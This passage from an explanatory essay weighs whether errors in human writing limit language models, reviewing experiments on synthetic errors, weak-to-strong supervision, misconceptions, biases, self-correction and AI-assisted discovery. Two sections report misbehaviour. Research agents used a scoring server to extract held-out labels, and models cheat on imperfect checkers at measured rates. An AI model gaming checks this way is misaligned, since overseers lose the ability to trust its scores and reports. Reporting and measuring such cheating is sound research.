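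Compared only with the particular wrong answer that the rule called for, the right answer still had about 65 percent of the probability at 474 million parameters, so it would be wrong to conclude that these networks had come to believe the false answers. Much of the lost probability went to other wrong answers, so the network may just have been less sure of its arithmetic. The two groups also trained on different problems, which could account for part of the gap. Still, the number of possible wrong answers was the same in both scores, and making the errors predictable was enough to remove the advantage of the truth.

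### Why the usual test exaggerates

Researchers who study contradictory training data usually show a model one right answer and one wrong answer and count how often it gives the right one more probability. Suppose half of the answers in a text are right and the other half are split evenly among ten different wrong answers. A model that copies these frequencies gives the right answer 50 percent and each wrong answer 5 percent. It scores 100 percent on the test because the right answer is ten times as probable as any single wrong one, even though the wrong answers together are just as probable. Krestnikov's networks with 86 million parameters scored 87.4 percent on this pairwise test, which is 37 points above chance, compared with 9 points by the full count.

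The same problem undermined two of his own experiments. He had started from an idea in information theory. With logarithms to base 2, the training penalty −log *p* is the number of bits needed to store the text using the model's predictions, so training amounts to a search for a short description of the text. A correct rule describes thousands of answers at once, whereas random mistakes have to be stored one by one. If models favor the truth because it compresses better, they should favor it more clearly when the competing system of false answers is more complicated.

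At first this seemed to happen. In one experiment, Krestnikov raised the number of false rules from one to ten, chosen at random for each problem, and the pairwise score rose from 47 to 90 percent. In the other, he kept a single false rule but made it depend on a table of constants. As the table grew from 1 entry to 64, the right answer's share against the one wrong answer in the text rose from 55.6 to 71.8 percent in his 86-million-parameter networks. But when he counted all the possible wrong answers, the right answer's share fell instead, from 47.9 to 38.7 percent in the first experiment and from 55.6 to 51.3 percent in the second. The models had only become less able to guess which wrong answer was coming. Krestnikov withdrew both results as evidence for compression, and now treats compression as the motivation for his work, not a mechanism he has measured.

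The exaggeration matters a great deal for the question of whether training makes models prefer the truth. It matters less to someone who just wants a correct answer, because the right answer still beats scattered wrong ones, as in a majority vote over sources. When the 86-million-parameter networks wrote out solutions, choosing the most probable token at every step, those trained on random errors got 52.8 percent right and those trained on the false rule got 35.5 percent. The gap was 10 points even at 3.5 million parameters, where the share shows no preference for the truth. So a model can answer correctly despite scattered errors in its training data without having a "truth compass", as long as the user takes its top answer.

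### Wikipedia, repetition and an exception

Krestnikov repeated the comparison on 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In the consistent version, his program replaced each name with the same other name throughout, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". After training on equal amounts of original and altered text, networks of up to 86 million parameters rated the original paragraph as more probable in 46 to 49 percent of comparisons. This pairwise test is fair because each paragraph has only one altered form. With random replacements, the networks chose the original about 70 percent of the time, but this figure means very little because a typical paragraph contained eight names and so had an enormous number of possible false versions. A model with no preference between true and false text would have chosen the original in nearly every comparison.

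All of these texts contained truth and error in equal amounts. When consistent errors instead made up 60 percent of the mathematics text, the smallest networks preferred the false answer in 72 percent of comparisons, and at 80 percent they preferred it in 90 percent. Repetition can also sway trained models when they read conflicting documents. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models and found that they favored claims from governments and newspapers over claims from individuals and social media, but that repeating a claim from the less credible sources could reverse this. The experiment concerns text in the user's prompt, not training, so it is only a parallel.

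The correct answer did beat one consistent error. The simplest version of the experiment with the table of constants had just one constant, so the false rule added the same amount to the first multiplication in every problem. The right answer's share was 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters and 62.6 percent at 3.5 million. There was only one possible wrong answer and the lengths matched, so neither of the usual artifacts can explain the result. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, but he points out that the false rule leaves the rest of each solution correct.

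Perhaps a false rule does worse when correct mathematics surrounds it. Another of his results suggests the same. When he added cross-checks between different kinds of problem to text with consistent errors, the pairwise score rose from 47 to 71 percent in the smallest networks and from 51 to 61 percent at 86 million parameters. He did not measure the full share for these texts, so the improvement could again be partly an artifact. The possibility deserves a proper test because real misconceptions are rarely isolated from everything else people have written. For instance, a false belief about a drug may have implications that hospital records contradict.

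### Learning a rule that no example showed

To correct an error in this way, a model must be able to learn from consequences. Some critics doubt that transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, can do this. They argue that transformers only *interpolate*, meaning they predict new cases from their similarity to training examples. If so, no amount of training could take a model beyond the patterns in its data.

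In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) built a task on which interpolation must fail. The data were rows of 101 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbors contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray hid the outcome of one of them by never scoring the network's predictions where that pattern occurred.

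Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, whose outcome is 1. The three most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all have the outcome 0, because changing any one cell turns an odd count into an even one. A majority of all seven visible patterns also gives 0, by four to three. Gray proved that a family of similarity-based methods must give the wrong answer in this situation.

The network could still learn the hidden outcome indirectly. It had to predict four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next, so a wrong prediction for a hidden cell caused errors in later predictions that did count. A small two-layer transformer found the missing outcome in 8 of 80 runs after short training. With more than four times as much training on the patterns where it had failed at first, it succeeded in 47 of 60 runs. In the successful runs, accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near zero until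 the network predicted about 85 percent of the visible cells correctly, then rose steeply. Below that level, its predictions are probably too noisy for one wrong prediction to stand out.

A second task was closer to how language models learn. Gray trained the network on chains of two operations on whole numbers, using 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations, and tested it on the missing pair. For the four pairs he analyzed in detail, the network got between 28 and 73 percent of new examples right, while the best interpolation method reached 18 percent. When the training text left out the intermediate steps, the network's scores fell to between 6 and 33 percent. Human writing is full of worked steps, so it might suit this kind of learning, but it is also far noisier than Gray's data.

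These results refute the claim that the transformer design confines a model to interpolation, because one clear success is enough to do so, even in a small network. They do not refute the argument from errors in human knowledge, because every outcome Gray's network was trained on was correct. The hidden outcome was missing from the data, not misreported, and Gray confirmed that two steps of visible cells contain enough information to determine it. If the data had always shown the wrong outcome for that pattern, the direct penalty would have pushed the network toward the mistake. The experiment does not show whether the indirect evidence could have outweighed that penalty.

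### Strong students with weak teachers

An older line of research gives faulty labels to a model that has already been through pretraining. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a team at OpenAI wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, the team had a small model label a set of examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

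(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 90 and the student gets 75, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students almost always outperformed their teachers. With a teacher at the level of GPT-2 (a model from 2019), GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80 percent when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher's labels. When predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap.

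The kind of mistake mattered as much as the number of mistakes. Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. When they flipped labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels, but when the errors came from a teacher that the student could imitate perfectly, it hardly improved on the teacher. In an extreme test, they added the teacher's answer to every question, and the recovered share of the gap dropped from about 20 percent to almost zero. Krestnikov's networks, which were trained from scratch, showed the same difference between predictable and unpredictable errors.

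Larger student models copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, but the team warned that this may not hold when the teachers are human. A large model's training data includes little that would help it imitate a small model's errors, but it includes an enormous amount of human writing, so the model may predict human errors easily.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) works out part of the theory for a simple class of students. Such a student inherits the errors it can represent and can filter out the rest. In one example, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Having several teachers does not solve the problem, because comparing them does not expose an error they all share. Three thermometers could show 21, 22 and 23 degrees because the true temperature is 22 and their errors cancel out, or because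 it is 20 and they all read too high. Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabeled data may not be enough to determine the best choice of teachers, but that a limited number of correct labels can be.

A few correct labels do help a lot in practice. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a teacher model's internal activity whether the teacher's answer was right. They then trained a student model only on the answers the network rated most likely to be right. On general-knowledge questions, the 13-billion-parameter model OLMo2 scored 73.8 percent before this training, 74.7 percent after training on unfiltered labels, 80.9 percent with filtered labels and 81.2 percent with correct ones. But the small network itself had to learn from correct answers to other questions. It worked on new questions in the same format but did worse on a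 different kind of task, such as chess puzzles after training on multiple-choice questions.

### Doing without correct labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could sort true from false without any correct labels, by having the models label examples themselves. Their algorithm searches for labels that do not contradict one another and that the model can easily predict from each other, then trains the model on them. This worked as well as training on the correct labels for checking mathematical solutions and for a test of common misconceptions. The method reached 80 percent accuracy at guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, while human labelers reached 60 percent.

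This is good evidence that pretrained models contain more knowledge than appears in their ordinary answers, and that a model can outperform the people who would otherwise supervise it. But coherence can only bring out a concept the model has already learned. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. The result on misconceptions is also less surprising than it looks, because a test of this kind needs an answer key. It can therefore include only misconceptions that somebody has already corrected, and the corrections are probably in the training text too.

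A deeper problem is that truth is not the only coherent way to label things. Labels based on "what most people believe" or "what a conservative would say" can fit together just as well. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods that use no correct labels, or only labels for much easier questions. When they added a note to mathematics problems saying that some character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were accurate, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

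No method that Canavan and colleagues tried was reliable, and combining methods only partly helped. They worked mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters that had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so a stronger model that can reason before answering might do better. They also point out that such failures would go unnoticed. The methods are most useful where nobody has the right answers, so nobody could see that a model had learned to report a popular belief.

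### From small models to frontier systems

The share for consistent errors stayed near 50 percent from 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters. It would probably stay there in a far larger network, because the scoring rule rewards matching the proportions in the text. Scale alone is therefore unlikely to make pretraining reject a false belief that appears in the text as often as the truth and conflicts with nothing else in it.

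The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. Krestnikov's result for random errors depended on the network's design as well as its size. On problems not seen in training, the share was 56.8 percent for a recent design with 418 million parameters and 51.2 percent for an older one with 413 million. Figures like these can't be used to estimate a frontier model's resistance to misinformation.

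Invented errors also lack most of the clues that come with real ones. In Krestnikov's text, only the mathematics shows whether a solution is right. Real claims have authors, dates and sources, and other writers often dispute them, so a model has more evidence for judging them. However, a real misconception can appear far more than four times as often as the truth.

Methods that succeed on small models can also fail on large ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning earlier weak-to-strong methods on two small models and recovered 23 percent of the gap. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which recovered 97 percent within five days at a cost of about $18,000. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a percentage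 point, which is within the noise. They suspect they had not found the right way to draw out the larger model's knowledge, and they tried only one simple method.

The agents also had a way to check their answers, which many fields lack according to the argument from errors. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct labels and returned a score. Some agents used the server to extract the labels for the examples they were least sure about. The agents' success is therefore better evidence of what AI can do with a checker than of what it can do without one.

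Anthropic used the coherence method of 2025 to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a large commercial model, without human labels. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. But the comparison measured the overall quality of the responses, not whether the assistant had avoided false beliefs shared by its training text and human labelers.

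## Tests of finished models: biases, contradictions and self-correction

If errors in human writing hold language models back, finished models should make the same mistakes as people, and larger models trained on more text should keep making them. The best-known early test found both patterns.

### Common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because they hold a false belief. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues call this an *imitative falsehood*, a false answer that a model gives because it is probable in the training text.

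An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The best model, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question reached 94 percent on a sample of 250 questions. When answers also had to be informative, the model scored 21 percent and the person 87 percent.

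Larger models were usually less truthful than smaller ones from the same family. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest was 17 percent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. This was partly because the small models' answers had so little content. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, which didn't allow empty answers, and no model did clearly better than random guessing on that version.

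Lin and colleagues' choice of questions exaggerates the problem, because they tried their first candidates on the largest GPT-3 and threw out the ones it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 of the final 817 questions. But larger models did better than smaller ones on questions that had the same form and did not involve a misconception, so odd wording does not explain the result.

Lin and colleagues expected that training models on goals other than imitation would help more than making them larger. The first results supported this, as InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback, and WebGPT, which could search the web, did better than the models in the main experiment, although still much worse than the person. Wen and colleagues' coherence method succeeded on TruthfulQA, so by 2025 a pretrained model must have encoded much of the difference between these misconceptions and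 the truth. A high score from a current model would be hard to interpret, because the questions and answers have been on the public web since 2021.

### Errors in logic

Logic puzzles can show whether models inherit people's faulty reasoning as well as their false beliefs. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) used syllogisms, where the task is to work out what follows from two premises. For example, if all bakers are artists and some bakers are chemists, then some artists are chemists. The researchers tested four sizes of Google's PaLM 2 that had only been through pretraining on all 64 possible forms, with 30 different sets of words for each. They compared the models' answers with those of 139 people in an earlier experiment.

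Some conclusion follows in 27 of the 64 forms. People got these right about half the time, and the best model about 75 percent. On most of the forms that people find hard, their wrong answers vary, but on a few nearly everyone makes the same mistake. For example, given that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, the great majority conclude that no artists are chemists. Only 3 percent correctly conclude that some chemists are not artists. The PaLM 2 models shared the three strongest fallacies of this kind, and the larger models were somewhat more prone to such fallacies than the smaller ones.

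This resembles the result of a majority vote, in which scattered mistakes cancel out and shared ones survive. But few texts contain worked syllogisms, so the models must have picked up the pattern less directly.

In the other 37 forms, the right answer is "nothing follows", which the models almost never gave. A model that got 75 percent of the first group right and none of the second would score about 32 percent overall. People are also reluctant to give this answer, but much less than the models are, so imitation does not fully explain the failure. Telling the models to think step by step made the failure worse.

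Two years later, *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 newer models on 160 syllogisms. Its task was easier, because a model only had to judge whether a given conclusion followed, and guessing would have scored about 50 percent. Six models scored above 95 percent, including Gemini 2.5 Flash at 99.6 percent.

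Poddar and colleagues also measured *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds true. For example, if everything with an engine needs oil and cars need oil, it does not follow that cars have engines, even though they do. On average, the models were 10.8 points more accurate when logic and plausibility agreed than when they conflicted. The difference was under 2 points for the four most accurate models, which included GPT-OSS-20B, but almost 32 points for the much larger Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. Differences in training therefore probably matter more than size.

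So better models have largely lost a bias that is common among people and presumably in their writing. But logical validity can be checked perfectly, and the argument from errors never ruled out progress in logic.

### Where the biases come from

People's judgments also depart from logic in other systematic ways. In *anchoring*, an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates toward it. A manager who has just been asked "Do you intend to allocate more than 74 percent?" will probably allocate more than one who hasn't. In *framing*, people respond differently to the same fact when it is described differently. For example, they may prefer a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent mortality rate.

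In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether models acquire such biases in pretraining or in *instruction tuning*, a later stage in which they learn from examples of requests and good responses. They trained each of two older models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on its own instruction data and on the other's, using three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 biases in each resulting model.

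Models had more similar biases when they shared a pretrained base than when they shared instruction data, which suggests that the biases did not come from the instruction data. On a score from −1 to 1 that measures how clearly items fall into groups, grouping the models by base scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned showed the same pattern.

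The evidence that the biases come from pretraining is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A score of 0.104 means the groups overlap heavily. OLMo and T5 also differ in design, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the pretraining text from the effect of the network's design. Some of the biases were almost absent before instruction tuning. One measure of belief bias rose from 0.00 to 0.53 in OLMo and from 0.03 to 0.39 in T5, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Itzhak and colleagues suppose that pretraining creates a hidden tendency that later training reveals.

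In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) followed a single model, Olmo-3-7B, through every stage of training, using the intermediate versions its developers had published. They gave it 4,442 prompts such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each, and then placed each choice in 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a bias *deep* if one answer dominated in both settings and *shallow* if it dominated only under the original wording. After instruction tuning, the model had a deep bias towards the monarch butterfly, which it chose every time under the original wording and in 93 percent of the everyday situations. Its bias towards 42 as a random number was shallow, because it gave that answer in 73 percent of tries under the original wording but in only 13 percent of the everyday situations.

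The deep biases were mostly present after pretraining, when they affected 9.8 percent of prompts, compared with 12.6 percent after the final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Shallow biases grew from 8.0 to 38.9 percent of prompts over the same period. When a model is asked to pick a butterfly, no choice is more correct than another, so these biases are preferences rather than false beliefs. But if false beliefs behave the same way, later training will leave most of those from pretraining in place and add new errors that depend on the wording of the question.

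Some biases clearly begin later in training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that a bias toward harmless options in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model appeared when its developers trained it on comparisons between chat responses. A sister model that went through the same sequence of stages, but with comparisons between better and worse reasoning, did not develop the bias.

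Biases that models copied from human writing should also point in the same direction as people's. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. Each model made 30 management decisions on a numbered scale, with and without a detail that should not matter. The bias score was

*s* = *k* · (μ_T − μ_C) / (*n* − 1),

where μ_T is the average choice with the irrelevant detail, μ_C the average choice without it, and *n* the number of options. The factor *k* is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction.

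The average score for anchoring was +0.163, a shift of about 1.6 options on an 11-option scale. The average for framing was −0.336, which means the models responded to irrelevant differences in framing, but in the opposite direction from people. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and the tendency to stick with a failing plan were also reversed in all seven models, although five decisions per bias were too few to establish this firmly.

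Earlier studies mostly found biases in the same direction as people's. Kraishan used newer models and a different scoring method, and either could explain the change. Later training may have overcorrected the models. A reversed bias is still a flaw, but it is hard to see how a model could have picked it up by copying people.

### The same question in other words

Brette complained that a model will answer that the Earth is round or flat depending on how you ask. Several recent tests measure this kind of inconsistency. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine models, with between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters, on differently worded questions about the same facts in law, medicine, finance and robotics, including questions that rest on a false assumption. It found that a model could have high average accuracy even though its answers were almost never robust to combined rewordings.

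All nine are small by current standards, and consistency seems to rise with ability. Poddar and colleagues tested models on 40 syllogisms, each in four versions: the original, one with nonsense words, one with the premises in the opposite order, and one with both changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on all four versions 99 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

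Different answers are not always contradictory, because a small change in wording can change what the question is about. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) tested two Claude models on figures in which two equal parts look unequal. When asked about the physical fact, the models gave the illusory answer between 0.4 and 13 percent of the time, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned first. When asked how the figure looked, they gave that answer 71 to 89 percent of the time, even though the prompt stated the true answer. Saying that one line looks longer correctly describes what people see.

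*Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) tested both whether models can predict human errors and whether they make the same errors. It used recreations of illusions on which an earlier study had tested 256 people. Leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were rarely fooled, but they could estimate how often each image fooled people. Their estimates correlated with the human error rates at 0.66 to 0.76, compared with 0.10 to 0.30 for their own answers. When Gemini was told to answer as a young adult, the illusions affected its answers 84 percent as strongly as they affect people, up from 20 percent.

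A model can therefore encode a human error without making it. This is good evidence against the simplest version of premise 2, in which a model that learns to predict people's mistakes must also repeat them. But psychologists have written about visual illusions for more than a century, describing both the common mistake and the correct answer, so we can't infer from the experiment what a model does with a mistake that nobody has described.

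### Can a model correct itself?

If models could find their own mistakes by thinking again, a lack of outside checks would matter much less. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reported that when a model reviewed its answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback, its accuracy tended to stay the same or fall. Some earlier successes had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which is a form of outside feedback.

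A little algebra shows how a second look can do harm. Suppose a model is right with probability *A*. A review repairs a wrong answer with probability *c* and spoils a right one with probability *b*. Accuracy after the review is

*A*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *A*)*c*,

which is higher than *A* only if *c*/*b* is greater than *A*/(1 − *A*). A model that starts at 80 percent must be more than four times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 95 percent, it must be more than 19 times as likely. For a widespread misconception, *c* is probably close to zero, because the review relies on the same weights as the first answer.

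Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has changed this in fields such as mathematics. Developers use it to train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1 (released in early 2025), which write out a long train of thought before they answer. If going back over a step leads to more correct answers, the model learns to do it more often. The model can then correct some of its mistakes without feedback from the user, but it learned to do so from an outside check during training.

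It is much less certain whether this habit helps with questions that have no checkable answer. Kraishan compared reasoning models with similar models that answered directly, or with the same model with reasoning turned off. In all four families, the reasoning version was slightly more biased, but the average difference of 0.031 could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.157). Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias either.

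However, the experiment covered only a narrow range of thinking lengths. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens on average whatever limit Kraishan set, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 at the highest setting. Recent models can use far more than this on a hard problem. Asking the models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring in all five decisions, but only by 0.015 on average, and the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance.

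### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A model's *reliability* is how consistently it answers correctly when a question is repeated or reworded. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the reliability of 18 current models with 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

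The team at Google drew up a list of basic skills from failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions for each skill. To qualify, a question had to produce at least one mistake when five models from the first half of 2026 each tried it four times. It also had to be simple, need no special knowledge, and make a failure by a leading model look absurd. The final test consists of 136 families of questions, each containing four close variants.

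On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly. They also succeeded at least once in every family, so they had the ability to solve all of them. But when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8 percent, with a range of 80.5 to 92.4. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

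For the best models, much of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. A lower score on the stricter measure therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a hidden weakness. The effect matters a great deal in long tasks. A job with 100 steps, each with a 97 percent chance of success, would go perfectly only 5 percent of the time unless something caught the errors along the way.

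Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than it did with text and symbols. These failures have little to do with contradictions in human knowledge, since no false belief in the training text explains why a model miscounts steaming mugs. The team started from five broad areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with a false premise. Only the last comes close to involving such contradictions.

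The test is also unsuitable for measuring shared errors, because Kelly and colleagues wanted questions that people answer easily, which excludes nearly everything that people and models both get wrong. It provides strong evidence that models' reliability lags behind their ability, but almost none about whether human misconceptions hold models back.

Other visual tests show a similar pattern. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 errors that 24 models made on tasks requiring an intuitive understanding of a picture. Perception errors made up 53 percent, errors about things the picture only implied made up 41 percent, and errors in abstract reasoning made up only 5 percent.

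*HumanSightBench* (2026) comes closest to showing a plateau in a single ability. Accuracy at counting was between 4.6 and 27.5 percent, although the models differed widely in overall accuracy. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, eight models had all failed the same 16 percent of the 2,876 questions in each of three runs. This fits Byrnes's idea that models may keep improving at some things and remain bad at others. But it does not support the explanation based on errors in text. Developers should also find it relatively easy to train models to count, since anyone can check a count.

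### Passing the check without doing the work

A model trained against an imperfect checker can develop a different flaw, because it can earn rewards by exploiting the checker's gaps. Models often learn to cheat this way during training, according to the security company Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker in December that includes a test of such cheating. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs across 25 scenarios, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The figures depend on the scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent on this test but 11 percent on CheatBench, a similar test from the Center for AI Safety described in IT Brew's *This AI safety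 org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Such cheating could hide a plateau, because scores would keep rising after the underlying ability stopped improving.

### Do these flaws reveal a permanent limit?

Language models' past failures have been a poor guide to the limits of their design, though critics sometimes take a striking failure as proof of a limit that no training can overcome. In 2021, Lin and colleagues gave the example of GPT-3 multiplying 1,241 by 123 and getting 14,812 instead of 152,643. Five years later, Kelly and colleagues mentioned AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

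Belief bias has nearly disappeared in the best models, and cheating is rare in some models but routine in other, broadly similar ones. These flaws would not vary so much with training if the models' design made them unavoidable. *Humanity's First Exam* is weaker evidence of progress. Models from earlier in the year had got each question wrong at least once, and the leading models of November got nearly all of them right. But one mistake in twenty tries was enough for a question to be included, so the earlier models may have done fairly well too.

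None of this guarantees that developers will fix the remaining flaws. Anchoring appeared in all seven models that Kraishan tested, and counting remains poor on HumanSightBench. Developers also tend to fix flaws after researchers have measured them. Once researchers publish a test with known answers, developers can see the problem and produce thousands of similar examples for training. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to problems like those in the tests.

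The larger difficulty is that if everyone shares a false belief, a test's answer key would list it as correct, and a model that rejected it would lose points. The successful repairs are therefore evidence against a fixed limit of the architecture, but they are little evidence about errors that nobody has noticed. A better test would use claims that experts rejected only after a model's training data ended, and check whether the model had already given reasons to doubt them.

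## Errors found and discoveries made with AI

A discovery can't be in an answer key before someone makes it, so the record of discoveries avoids the main weakness of tests with known answers. Until recently, that record supported the argument for a plateau. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question*, a blog post from early 2025, quotes Dwarkesh Patel asking a scientist why language models that had memorized nearly all of human knowledge hadn't made even one new connection that led to a discovery. He said that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and realize that this pointed to a cure.

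The post's author joked in 2023 that models had probably made discoveries and people just hadn't asked for them. Two years later the author was less sure, and Patel reported that nobody had given him a good answer.

The question was awkward because the models didn't lack information. They had been trained on text from every specialty, so links between distant fields should have been the easiest discoveries for them. On the plateau argument, a model that has learned true and false claims without sorting them can suggest many connections but can't tell which are real. Another explanation is that perhaps models could already produce a good idea among a hundred bad ones, but nobody had time to test them all. If so, discoveries should have followed once developers trained models against automatic checks and let them work for longer, and in some fields they did.

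### Where discovery sped up

An August 2026 survey of public records looked for changes in the rate of discovery, whether or not anyone credited AI. Its compilers had AI agents collect every data series they could find, from lists of security flaws to speed records in computing, and checked whether the slope changed around January 2026. They audited the results but warned that mistakes probably remained. This method avoids disputes about who deserves credit, but it can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in the same months, and it misses whatever companies keep private.

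The rise was sharpest for software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. The developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by June 24, 2026, about eight times the 2025 rate. The encryption library OpenSSL had 6 in 2025 and 39 by August 5, 2026, about eleven times the 2025 rate, and AI systems found at least 18 of the 39. Microsoft's rate rose to about 2.5 times its 2025 level, but only 1.3 percent of those flaws showed any sign of AI involvement.

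The number of software flaws can grow faster than the danger they pose. The security firm VulnCheck found that the number of recorded flaws grew by 45 percent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers exploited grew by 10 percent. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws connected to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21.

The survey found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but only modestly. In 2026, AI had helped to solve three problems from five well-known lists. The number of new combinatorics preprints rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but this count doesn't measure how important the work was.

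In optimization, where the aim is to beat a record for speed, size or strength, none of the seven series clearly accelerated. The chess engine Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 on fixed hardware. Only one change to its code is credited to a language model, and it made the engine 0.6 percent faster. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI systems made five of the accepted improvements, which together account for a fairly small share of the progress.

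There are several possible reasons why some fields sped up and others did not. People may have spent far more on searching for security flaws than on chess engines. Some problems may suit language models better than others. AI companies may also keep better algorithms secret, because faster training saves them money, and an acceleration can go unnoticed where records are poor. If spending explains the difference, optimization should speed up as soon as someone pays for it, whereas a difference in difficulty would last longer.

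The optimization results also count against a simple version of the view that AI succeeds wherever results are easy to check, since few things are easier to check than how long a program takes to run. Easy checking may be necessary for rapid discovery, but it doesn't seem to be enough, perhaps because decades of work have already found most of the easy improvements.

### Mathematics since August

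The survey's caution about mathematics was out of date within weeks, as progress on the Riemann hypothesis shows. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line. If it is true, mathematicians know much more about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

On August 10, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had proved along the way that at least 67.2 percent of the points lie on the line, up from 41.6 percent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* commented that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

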